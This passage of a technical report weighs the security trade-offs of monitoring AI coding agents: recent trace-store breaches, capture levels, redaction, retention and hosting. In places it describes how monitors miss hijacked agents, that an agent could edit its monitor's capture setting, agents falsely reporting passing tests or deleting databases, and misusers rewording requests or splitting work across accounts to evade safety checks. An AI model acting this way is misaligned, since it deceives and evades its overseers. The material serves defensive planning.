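The breach also shows the limits of a zero data retention promise. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks does not, by default, keep prompts and responses from its inference service, which runs models for customers, and that the company found no evidence that anyone had taken them. Notion's transcripts leaked anyway because they were in a dataset that the intruders reached. Neither company has explained why the dataset was there. Notion may have sent the chats in large batches, which a provider has to store at least until it has processed them. A company that grades its traces in batches should therefore check whether the provider's promise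 covers uploaded files as well as live requests.

Notion needed almost a week to find out what data it had lost. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. Fireworks did not warn that customer data might be involved until 6 November, and it confirmed the final dataset on 8 November.

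### What Warp has confirmed

Warp's software lets developers direct coding agents and review their work, so its records probably resemble a monitoring tool's more than Notion's chats do. Far less is known about the breach itself. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026) describes it, based on BleepingComputer's reporting.

Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, confirmed that attackers had exploited a vendor in Warp's infrastructure and that Warp had detected this within hours. The data at risk were logs of agents' decisions and telemetry on how people use the product. Lloyd estimated that roughly 1% of users might be affected. Warp claims at least 800,000 users on its website, so Antipov (2026), in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой*, puts the number at about 8,000. Warp notified the users it had identified, informed the police and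 hired the security company CrowdStrike.

Lloyd also said that the attackers used a swarm of AI agents and a very sophisticated technique. This may be true, but Warp has published no technical evidence for it, and a company that has just lost its users' data has a reason to describe the attackers as formidable.

Warp has not named the vendor or the flaw, or disclosed whether the logs contained source code, prompts or credentials. It noticed the attack on 23 October, the same day as the incident at Fireworks' cloud provider, but without the vendor's name, the matching dates don't show that the two are connected. Antipov found no established link between the Warp attack and a theft of API keys from OpenCode, another coding platform, a few days earlier. That theft affected about 1.4% of OpenCode's users and left some with unauthorised charges of up to $1,700.

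Warp's logs could contain transcripts, files attached to prompts and other uploads. Its documentation says it stores these for agents that run in its cloud service so that customers can inspect past runs. Warp also applies redaction to all AI interactions, which should have removed some credentials. It is unclear what the attackers took, because the vendor may have held only part of this data and redaction can miss things. Warp does not appear to have published a fuller account by early December 2026.

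| | Cursor | Notion | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed | Coding-agent traces | AI chat transcripts | Agent logs and telemetry |
| Purpose of the records | Training models | Classifying how customers use AI | Not stated for the exposed logs |
| Way in | Key issued to Fireworks | Dataset at Fireworks | Unnamed vendor |
| Share affected | Under 0.05% of users | Under 1% of workspaces | Roughly 1% of users, estimated |
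| Credentials in the records | Yes, for under 0.01% of customers | Possible, if users pasted them in | Not disclosed |
| Known further access | Internal services, then the extension cache | None reported | Not disclosed |

### How many breaches nobody hears about

The incidents at Cursor, Notion, Uber and Warp could be two breaches or four, depending on how one counts. Cursor, Notion and the ride-hailing company Uber, which lost driver's licence data, all traced their losses to Fireworks. But David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

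Some thefts probably go unnoticed. At Uber, the attacker logged in with the supplier's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never fired. Uber learned of the problem from the supplier two days later. A thief who copies traces using a legitimate key and then does nothing conspicuous may leave no sign that the victim would recognise.

Companies also don't disclose every theft they notice. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general, as American breach laws generally require when a company loses personal data such as licence numbers. Those laws mostly do not cover source code or API keys, so a company that loses only those may have no legal duty to tell the public. Cursor published its first notice on the day it found the malicious extension and explained the stolen traces two weeks later. If the attacker had quietly sold the keys instead, Cursor would presumably still have told the affected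 customers, but it might not have told the public.

The true number of breaches is the known number divided by the fraction that victims both notice and disclose. If four breaches are known, and victims notice half of all breaches and disclose half of those, the true number is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 16. If they notice 10% and disclose 20% of those, it is 200. Nobody has measured how often victims notice breaches of trace stores, or how often they disclose the ones they notice.

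First reports also tend to be incomplete. Fireworks at first had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets, and Notion at first found only test data, but both revised their accounts within about a month. Warp's account dates from the first days of its investigation, so its 1% estimate could easily change.

The cases with detailed public accounts are probably also worse than average. Cursor had to explain itself at length because the attacker went on to target its users. If a thief had copied a similar bucket and found only expired keys, the victim would have had much less to explain. Cursor's experience therefore helps estimate how bad a monitor breach could get, but a company that used it as the typical cost in the break-even formula would probably overestimate its losses.

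## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

The attacker who copied Cursor's traces needed only one credential that still worked. The number of working credentials in a monitor depends largely on the company that installs it, which can choose how much of each session to record, what to mask and when to delete the records.

### What each level of capture can reveal

Grafana Labs sells a monitoring product, Agent Observability, with a setting for how much it records. According to Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, the integrations for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents have three modes:

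- `metadata_only`, the default, records the model, the token usage, the names of the tools and the timing. Prompts, replies, tool calls and results stay on the developer's machine.
- `no_tool_content`, going by its name, adds the conversation but leaves out what went into the tools and what came back.
- `full` records everything.

Watcher has the opposite default.

In the earlier example of the database password, metadata would show only that the agent read a file and ran a command. The middle mode should omit the password from both the file and the command, though the agent might repeat it in a reply. Full capture stores the password as it appears in both the file and the command.

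Grafana's setting is stored in a file in the developer's home directory. An agent running under the developer's account could probably edit that file, so a company that relies on the same mode being set everywhere should check what data reaches the server.

Going by what each mode stores, a reviewer could expect to find roughly the following:

| Misconduct | Metadata only | Conversation without tool content | Everything |
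|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself for hours and runs up a bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent uses a forbidden tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer asks for something against company policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent reports that tests passed when they failed | No | Only the false report | Yes |
| Agent deletes the wrong database | No | If the agent mentions it | Yes |
| Hidden text in a file redirects the agent | Rarely | If the replies change | Usually |

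In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs to tools, their outputs or both. The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used only metadata scored about 0.64, while those that read the arguments and results scored about 0.89 or more, with the best reaching 0.975. These attacks change what a call contains but leave the sequence of calls much as it was.

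Detection from metadata scored much higher, at 0.898, when the training and test sessions shared tasks, because a detector could learn which tools belonged to which task. If a vendor says its product finds attacks from metadata alone, a buyer should ask whether the vendor tested it on new tasks. The content scores may also be inflated. All the attacked sessions in Zavrak's main dataset came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognize that model's style.

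A monitor may not need tool results to catch a hijacked agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, which shows a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls with their arguments, but not the results. It scored 0.930 on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. Grafana has no documented mode that records only the request and the tool calls with their arguments. Such a mode would omit the text of the configuration file but still record the command that contains the password.

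Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers hijack 20 of 1,000 sessions, and a detector catches 16 of them but also flags 15% of the other 980. A reviewer then has 163 alerts to read, and 147 are false. Abbasi and colleagues got a similar result for AlignmentCheck running on an open model. With 2% of sessions hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alerts were right. Metadata gives the reviewer very little evidence for telling real attacks from false alerts, so they would have to ask for the transcript on the developer's machine, which the agent's software might already have deleted.

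A company can also have the monitor grade the full text as it arrives, then keep the score and discard the content. A thief would find much less, but nobody could check a doubtful score or run a better grading model over old sessions. It probably makes more sense to vary the level of recording by agent, with full capture for agents that can change production systems and only metadata for those that can't do much harm.

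### How redaction works and why it misses secrets

A pattern-based redactor searches for text in known formats. Many API keys start with a fixed prefix, so a pattern can look for that prefix followed by a long run of letters and digits. This method is fast and predictable, but it only finds formats that somebody has added. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, masked keys from OpenAI and Anthropic but missed some Google access tokens until a contributor added a pattern for them. Patterns can also miss passwords that people make up, which may have no recognisable format.

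A known type of key can also appear in an unexpected place. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line included an Azure OpenAI key as the fallback value of a variable. A scanner that looks for a label, an equals sign and a key would miss it.

Model-based redactors also use the surrounding text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that can run on a laptop, splits text into tokens and estimates how well each possible label fits each token. A label either marks the token as not sensitive or gives its position in a sensitive passage and one of eight categories, such as names, phone numbers and secrets. The filter then picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that it masks a whole password rather than fragments of it. Users can adjust this second step to mask more or less.

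How well this works depends heavily on the text. The usual measure is recall, the share of sensitive text that the redactor finds. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report these results for secrets:

| Test material | Recall |
|---|---|
| Credentials in code files | 96.5% |
| Synthetic sentences, with a clue such as "my password is" before the secret | 70.8% |
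| Synthetic sentences, with the clue after the secret | 41.6% |
| The secret with no clue | 36.1% |

In the code files, about a quarter of the tokens that the model marked as secret were not secret. Without context, a random password looks like a file's checksum or a made-up example, so a user who sets the model to flag more strings will also lose more harmless ones. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the model misses some secrets, including new credential formats, tokens specific to one project and secrets split up by surrounding syntax.

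An agent's trace contains all of these kinds of text. A configuration file resembles the code files in the test, while the output of a command that prints a password on a line by itself is closer to the bottom row of the table. Traces also contain repeated text. If a redactor has a 96.5% chance of catching a password each time, and the password appears in ten different contexts, the chance that it misses at least one copy is 1 − 0.965^10, or about 30%. That figure assumes the misses are independent, and it is lower if the redactor tends to catch or miss all the copies together, as it often will.

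Model-based redactors do much better on easy material. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every referee's name, while the three designs that used a model caught everything. But the résumés all had the same layout and drew on only five referees' names, and the test did not score passwords or keys. The fastest model-based design took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with more than nine seconds for a typical call to a language model, so delay is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone.

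Redactors score lower on harder documents. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) scores them from 0 to 1 on 200 hand-labelled documents, with penalties for masking too much or too little. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the largest general-purpose models averaged 0.71. People masked 89.4% of the items that the benchmark treats as always sensitive, but only 47.7% of those that depend on context, and they disagreed about which of these to mask. A company therefore needs to write down what it wants masked, because everyone will agree about passwords but probably not about customer names or the titles of unannounced projects.

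*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaked secrets under real development conditions. A company can run its own small test by planting fake credentials in the formats it uses, letting agents work with them for a week, and then searching the monitor's database for them.

### What redaction costs

Masking can make an agent fail at its tasks if it changes what the agent reads. When Xia and Park replaced sensitive values with generic labels in the text sent to the agent's model, success on 200 test tasks fell from at least 93.5% to 2.5%, because the model no longer had usable file paths. A monitor can avoid this by masking only its own copy of the text.

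The people who read that copy still lose information they may need. *PerceptFence* (2026), a study of assistants that watch a user's screen, found that pattern-based redaction removed a server's address in 45 of 45 cases and the name of a stored secret in 50 of 50. It points out that an engineer debugging that screen would lose the details they were asking about. An investigator trying to work out which server an agent had logged into would have the same problem.

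Masking personal details seems to interfere less with monitoring. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), replacing details such as names and email addresses barely changed how accurately a tracing method could identify which of several agents wrote each text. However, that redaction did not alter commands, where a reviewer would look for most misconduct by a coding agent.

None of these tests measured how many incidents a monitor misses once it masks credentials. Precise masking probably causes few additional misses, because a reviewer rarely needs to know what a password was, only that it was a password and where the agent sent it. Numbered placeholders preserve that information. If the same password appears as "SECRET_1" throughout a session, a reviewer can see that the agent read it in a configuration file and later posted it to an outside website.

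Linking sessions is harder. Xia and Park compute labels for file paths and hostnames from the original value and a secret key that changes each session, so the labels alone do not connect sessions. A monitor that used one key for the whole company could show every session in which a password appeared, but a thief who stole both the traces and the key could test guesses at weak passwords until one produced a label in the traces.

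### Masking before storage and scanning afterwards

Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, describes a flaw reported on Hermes's bug tracker in autumn 2026. When a request to a model failed, Hermes saved the whole request for debugging, including the header that carries the login token. Users could export their profile, and the exporter left out the obvious places for secrets: settings, login files, logs and session transcripts. Nobody had put the debugging files on that list, so the export included them, with the tokens in plain text.

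Foma found seven such files on its own installation, each with a working token. It then made a dummy installation with a fake token and ran a forensic tool on it, of the kind investigators use after a break-in. The tool copied the token, unaltered, into its evidence file. Fixing the exporter did not close this second route, because the tool read the debugging file directly.

Hermes now masks the login header and redacts the rest of the request before it writes the file, which protects every later copy. Files written before the change are not altered. Cursor responded to its breach partly by scanning its stores for secrets, which finds a credential only after it has been written. Until the scan runs, a thief can read the credential, and any backup made before then keeps it.

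When somebody adds a pattern for a new kind of key, a scanner can check old traces for it, whereas masking on arrival helps only with new ones. A company should use both scanning and masking. It should also list everything the monitor writes, including error reports and support bundles, because even an excellent redactor can't remove secrets from files it never processes. By default, Grafana does not capture full provider requests and responses, which avoids one source of such files.

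Since Watcher stores its traces unmasked, its customers depend mainly on deletion to limit what a thief can find in them.

### What Watcher's retention period deletes

Watcher keeps session content indefinitely unless an administrator sets a retention period of between 7 and 365 days. A daily clean-up program then deletes messages and tool-call records past that period, along with the blocking decisions and grades linked to them.

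The retention period starts from a session's last activity. With a 30-day period, if a developer returns to the same session every two weeks for six months, a password recorded on the first day stays in the database for those six months and another 30 days.

Some things survive the deletion, according to Apollo Research:

- Explanations and summaries from reviews of whole sessions remain, and these can quote sensitive passages.
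- The text of notifications remains in its original, unmasked form.
- For each tool call, Watcher keeps the time, its decision and the scores, but not the tool's name or arguments.
- Backups, copies in other systems and files on developers' machines are unaffected.

If a reviewing model had written down the password an agent used to log in, the password would remain in that text after the trace was deleted. A later full upload of the same session also restores its deleted messages. To be sure a password is gone, an administrator should search the summaries and notifications for it and give backups an expiry date, though changing the password is usually quicker.

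Grafana keeps conversations and evaluation results for 30 days by default. Customers who want a different period, from 14 days to a year, have to ask its support staff. Technical measurements that agents send to Grafana by a separate route follow their own retention rules, so customers have to check both sets of rules.

### How many live credentials a store holds

The value of a short retention period depends on how long credentials stay valid. Let c be the number of new credentials that enter the store each day, R the retention period in days, and V the number of days for which each credential works. A stolen credential is useful only if the store still has it and it has not expired. If agents see each credential on the day somebody issues it, then once the store has been running for a while, the number of live credentials in it is:

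c × the smaller of R and V

Suppose a company records 10,000 sessions a day and 0.1% of them contain a new credential, so c is 10. The figures in this example are invented.

| Each credential works for | Kept for 365 days | Kept for 30 days | Kept for 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | 3,650 | 300 | 70 |
| 90 days | 900 | 300 | 70 |
| 1 day | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If credentials last 90 days, cutting retention from a year to 90 days would remove three-quarters of the traces but no live credentials. Shorter retention removes live credentials only when it is shorter than their lifetime. Switching to one-day credentials cuts the number of live credentials in the traces from 900 to 10 without deleting any traces.

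The formula overstates the number of live credentials in the store if agents first read them some time after they were issued. If a 90-day credential is equally likely to be at any age when an agent first reads it, the store holds about 450 live credentials with one year of retention and about 250 with 30 days. Shortening retention then helps somewhat less than it does in the table.

Redaction reduces every number in the table in proportion to its recall. Of 900 live credentials, about 32 would remain at the 96.5% recall that Privacy Filter achieved on code, and 575 at the 36.1% it achieved without clues, either of which would be enough for an attacker like Cursor's.

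Short-lived credentials look like the best option, but many of the tools that agents use don't support them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a login standard that can issue temporary tokens. The top row of the table applies to fixed keys, and its numbers would keep rising if no retention period were set.

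A competitor or an attacker looking for security flaws could still use source code from a year-old trace, even if developers have since changed parts of it. The same is true of customer records and internal plans. Using credentials that expire after a day doesn't protect any of this, so a company whose main asset is its code has a reason to delete traces early, however well it manages its passwords.

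### Duties to keep logs

The law can set a minimum retention period. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

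The duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The earlier date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

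An agent that fixes bugs in a company's website would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications probably would. If the monitor's traces were the only logs of the screening agent, Grafana's default retention period of 30 days would be too short.

Article 26 requires companies to keep logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, but it does not itself call for a copy of every prompt and tool result. A company could perhaps meet the duty with a sparse log of events and delete the monitor's full traces sooner, but it should ask a lawyer before building the system. Not recording something is probably easier to defend than deleting a log early. However, European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month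 minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

### How much history investigators need

Investigators usually want more history than a cautious security team would like to keep. If an agent weakened a login check in March and somebody noticed in June, a company that keeps traces for 30 days would already have deleted the record of that session. A company can roughly estimate how long to keep traces by checking how long its past incidents took to discover. If a fifth of them took more than 30 days, a 30-day limit would lose the traces for about a fifth of future cases.

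Deletion can also make it harder to respond to a breach of the monitor. A thief who copied the database in January still has the traces that the company deleted in February, and the company may no longer be able to tell which passwords were in them. To avoid this, the company can keep a separate list that names the credentials that appeared in each session but omits their values. The list would help a thief map the company's systems, but it would not let them log in to anything.

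Most companies could sensibly keep full traces for a month or two and metadata for a year or more, with a way to exempt particular sessions from deletion while someone investigates them. Watcher's retention setting applies to the whole organisation, so its customers may have to export those sessions before the clean-up program deletes them. They then have to protect each exported copy and remember to delete it when the investigation ends.

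## Deciding where the records are kept and who can read them

A password that gets past redaction stays readable in the monitor's storage until somebody deletes it. Who can read it depends on where and how the company keeps its records, and there are four main arrangements. The monitoring vendor can host the records, or the company can host them itself. The vendor can also store them encrypted under a key that the company controls. The monitor can also process them inside isolated hardware, which is meant to keep out even the people who run the machines.

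Encryption can protect records while they are stored on a disk or in a backup, and while they cross a network. But a grading model needs readable text, so some program has to decrypt each session before the model can judge it. Anyone who controls that program can usually read the session too.

### Storage at the vendor

When the vendor hosts the monitor, the vendor's employees with database access can read every trace, and so can the programs that run the dashboard and call the grading models. Disk encryption protects the records if someone steals a disk, but the database still decrypts them for anyone with a valid login. If the vendor keeps all its customers' traces in one database, one stolen login could expose all of them. A buyer should ask how the vendor separates customers' traces and which of the vendor's credentials can read more than one customer's.

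Encryption in transit ends at the first machine that decrypts the traffic, and that machine may belong to another supplier. OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses, each within its own region, so Cloudflare's machines handle the readable request before OpenAI's do. A monitoring vendor may well have a similar arrangement.

Courts can also demand records from a vendor that holds them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI also had to produce 20 million chats in the suit. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected, because it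 never had their data. A court can also order a company that hosts its own traces to produce them, but that company would know about the order and could contest it.

### What a self-hosted Watcher still sends out

Self-hosting a monitoring tool prevents the vendor from reading the records. Apollo Research states that a self-hosted Watcher sends Apollo no usage analytics, error reports or other telemetry. The lasting copy of each trace stays in the customer's own database, where the customer's database administrators can read it.

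Watcher still sends session content outside the company for grading. In its default configuration, all four grading stages call OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides the two live stages, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra does the thorough review after a session goes quiet, and gpt-6-luna writes the summaries. If gpt-6.1-terra refuses a review because of its content filter, Watcher sends the review to Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Sessions that trip a filter probably include a lot of security work, such as an agent testing an exploit, so some of a company's most sensitive sessions may go to both providers.

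The company negotiates its own terms with the providers for these calls. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and responses. If a company hosts Watcher itself but leaves everything else at the default, OpenAI could therefore hold a month of its graded sessions. Customers that OpenAI has approved for zero data retention avoid most of this, but the arrangement doesn't cover uploaded files or batch jobs, which OpenAI keeps until someone deletes them. If a company regraded a year of old sessions in batches to save money, those sessions wouldn't have the protection it had arranged for live grading.

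A company can avoid all of this by grading with a model on its own hardware. Watcher lets customers replace the default models, but Apollo Research tests only the defaults and warns that others may make the monitor perform worse. In the break-even formula, a local model reduces the cost of a breach but may reduce the share of agent losses that the monitor prevents. To measure the second effect, a company could run a few hundred old sessions, including some with known misconduct, through both sets of models and compare what each set catches.

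Watcher can use WorkOS, an outside login service, to sign users in and track who belongs to which organisation. WorkOS doesn't need any transcripts, but an intruder who could get it to identify them as an administrator might be able to read every session. In Watcher's other sign-in mode, the company's own proxy server identifies users and WorkOS isn't used.

Slack alerts are optional as well. Administrators can set them to leave out the grading model's summaries and raw tool content, although the remaining findings may still quote the transcript. Administrators can also route alerts through a relay inside the company's network, which could remove more text before forwarding them.

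### Whether the company can guard a server better than the vendor

Self-hosting makes the company responsible for backups, database upgrades and security patches, as LangSmith's self-hosting customers were when Miggo found its flaw.

Suppose a monitoring product has two serious flaws a year. The vendor patches its own service 2 days after each becomes known, and a company that hosts the product itself takes 30 days. The vendor's service is then exposed for 4 days a year and the company's server for 60. If nothing else differs, self-hosting is safer only if, on any given exposed day, attackers are less than one-fifteenth as likely to break into the company's server as into the vendor's service.

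These figures are invented, but a difference of that size is plausible if the server accepts connections only from the company's internal network. An outsider would first have to get into that network, whereas anyone on the internet can reach a hosted vendor's login page. If the company's server is also open to the internet, it has much less of an advantage, though an attacker would still gain less from breaching it than from breaching a service with hundreds of customers.

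The calculation covers only known flaws. Self-hosting also removes the risk of someone stealing a vendor employee's login, but adds the risk that the company misconfigures its own server. A company with a private network and staff who patch within days should probably self-host. A start-up with nobody on call is probably better off with a competent vendor, especially if it keeps little in its traces.

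### Keys that the customer holds

OpenAI offers its business customers a way to control the encryption of data it stores for them, and the same method would work for a monitoring vendor. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, it uses envelope encryption, which involves two kinds of key:

1. OpenAI generates a data key, which encrypts the customer's records.
2. The customer's key service, run by a cloud provider such as Amazon, encrypts the data key with a master key that OpenAI never sees.
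3. OpenAI stores the encrypted records and the encrypted data key.
4. To read a record, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt the data key.

This storage is safer than an ordinary database backup because a thief who copies it gets nothing readable. A stolen data key decrypts only the records encrypted with it, and only if the thief also has a copy of them.

The last step is the weak point because OpenAI's service can't work without a standing role in the customer's cloud account that has permission to encrypt and decrypt. An intruder who takes over the running service could use that permission without stealing any key. A monitor that grades every session would be decrypting all day, so the intruder's requests might not stand out in the key service's log.

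A customer that holds its own encryption key can withdraw the vendor's permission to use it at any time, which makes the stored records unreadable to the vendor and to any intruder in the vendor's systems. Withdrawing permission also stops the monitor, and it doesn't protect plaintext that an intruder has already copied. Customer-held keys are therefore most useful against stolen backups and for leaving a vendor without trusting it to delete everything.

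### Hardware isolation

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a way to protect data while a program is using it. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that other software on the machine can't read. In principle, this prevents the server's administrators and the cloud company's staff from reading the data. It can also protect a provider's proprietary grading model, which a customer could run on its own servers without being able to copy it.

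Before sending anything, the customer needs to know which program is running inside. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the chip, a process called remote attestation. The customer's machine verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches that of a program the customer trusts. It sends the data only after both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only that program can read it.

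A fingerprint is useful only if somebody has inspected the program it belongs to. If outsiders can build the program from published source code and get the same fingerprint, they can check what it does with the data. Otherwise, attestation proves only that the vendor is running the program it says it is running. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an openly inspectable system of this kind, points out that Google's Private AI Compute is closed-source and that Google offers no compiled version for inspection either. Anthropic has published only a high-level overview of its approach.

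Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others. Each update also changes the program's fingerprint, so somebody has to approve the new one. If the vendor can do that alone, so can an intruder who steals its approval key, and the intruder could approve a version that sends the plaintext elsewhere. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists software updates among their challenges, along with appeals and incident handling.

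The table compares the arrangements and splits self-hosting by where the grading model runs. The last row assumes that the grading model also runs inside isolated hardware. If an isolated monitor calls an ordinary model provider, the provider can read what the monitor sends.

| Arrangement | Who can read at rest | Who can read in transit | Who can read during grading | What one stolen key opens |
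|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | The vendor | The vendor and any network company that decrypts for it | The vendor and the model provider | Database login: possibly every customer's traces |
| Self-hosted, outside grading models | The company | The company, and the provider's network suppliers for grading requests | The company and the model provider | Database login: all of the company's traces |
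| Self-hosted, local grading models | The company | The company | The company | Database login: all of the company's traces |
| Vendor storage, customer-held key | The vendor's running service, while it has permission | Same as vendor-hosted | The vendor and the model provider | Data key: the records it encrypted, if the thief has a copy |
| Isolated hardware | The approved program | The approved program, if decryption happens inside it | The approved program | Storage login: only encrypted text. Key that approves new software: possibly everything |

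An attacker with a stolen administrator login can read sessions under all five arrangements, because each includes a dashboard that shows decrypted sessions to anyone using a login with permission to see them.

### Why Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts

Most monitors send session content to a model provider, so the provider's retention rules affect how many copies of a trace exist. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its rules for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for these models for at least 30 days, and zero data retention is not available by default. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

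Anthropic's main reason for retaining data was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If, for illustration, each version has a 1% chance, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A safety system that checks each request separately and keeps no record might never detect the pattern. The retained data also protects customers whose credentials are stolen. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that thieves sometimes use such credentials, and that this is hard to spot without a record of normal traffic.

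Many customers understood this and still objected. Some had contracts with Anthropic that promised zero retention, and they had to give up that protection to use the new models. Banks and other regulated businesses told Anthropic that when another company stores their data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also have rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not qualify. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

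The objection also makes sense for security reasons. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers can read it through a logged process. A retained copy is one more store that an intruder could break into, held by a company that also has thousands of other customers' data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted in August that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt something similar.

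### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI took a different approach, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) to keep offering zero data retention and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that serious risks may appear only when somebody looks at many interactions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

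The data moves as follows:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt to an OpenAI model and gets a reply. OpenAI's existing safety systems check that exchange alone.
2. The prompt and reply go into storage, either on infrastructure the customer controls or at OpenAI, encrypted with keys the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together, looking for patterns of misuse.
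4. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to share some of them to contest the decision.

Zero data retention has one exception. OpenAI keeps any image that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has a person review it, because American law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind.

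In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert. Gogia added that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data. The customer now has to keep the evidence and investigate.

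The difference soon narrowed. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that customers' data would be stored in infrastructure they own, with monitoring "done via automated systems we provide to you" (The Stack, *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*). Anthropic formally announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. The software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys.

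Both sides were partly right. OpenAI now accepts Anthropic's point that a safety system needs some memory of past requests, and Anthropic now accepts its customers' point that the memory can be kept somewhere else. But Anthropic's original rule kept the evidence together, which neither new system fully does. If an attacker spreads one operation across accounts at five companies, each company sees a fifth of the evidence, and no investigator sees all of it unless the companies share it. Sending the evidence to the customer also works badly when the customer is misusing the model, though OpenAI can at least act on the category and severity.

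### Where both systems stood in November

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation cited the white paper and a set-up guide, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a general launch. The documentation describes two versions of the system. In one, customers who want zero data retention must provide their own storage. In the other, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised customer-controlled keys for data it stores, but its description of these logs doesn't mention who holds the keys, so a customer should ask.

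OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. If it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. The two companies' terms therefore differ less than the August announcements suggested.

Anthropic still described its system as a phased rollout beginning in autumn 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal applications, and can withdraw this at any time. The Claude models that Watcher uses for grading by default are not covered models, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply to them. But zero data retention is normally unavailable in any workspace with access to a covered model, so a company whose developers use Fable 5.2 should put the monitor's grading key in a separate workspace.

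### Which promises outsiders can check

A customer that keeps the logs in its own storage can confirm that they are there, see in its access records when the provider's software reads them, and cut off that access. It can also compare the alerts it receives with the sessions that caused them. People without a contract can check only what the companies publish.

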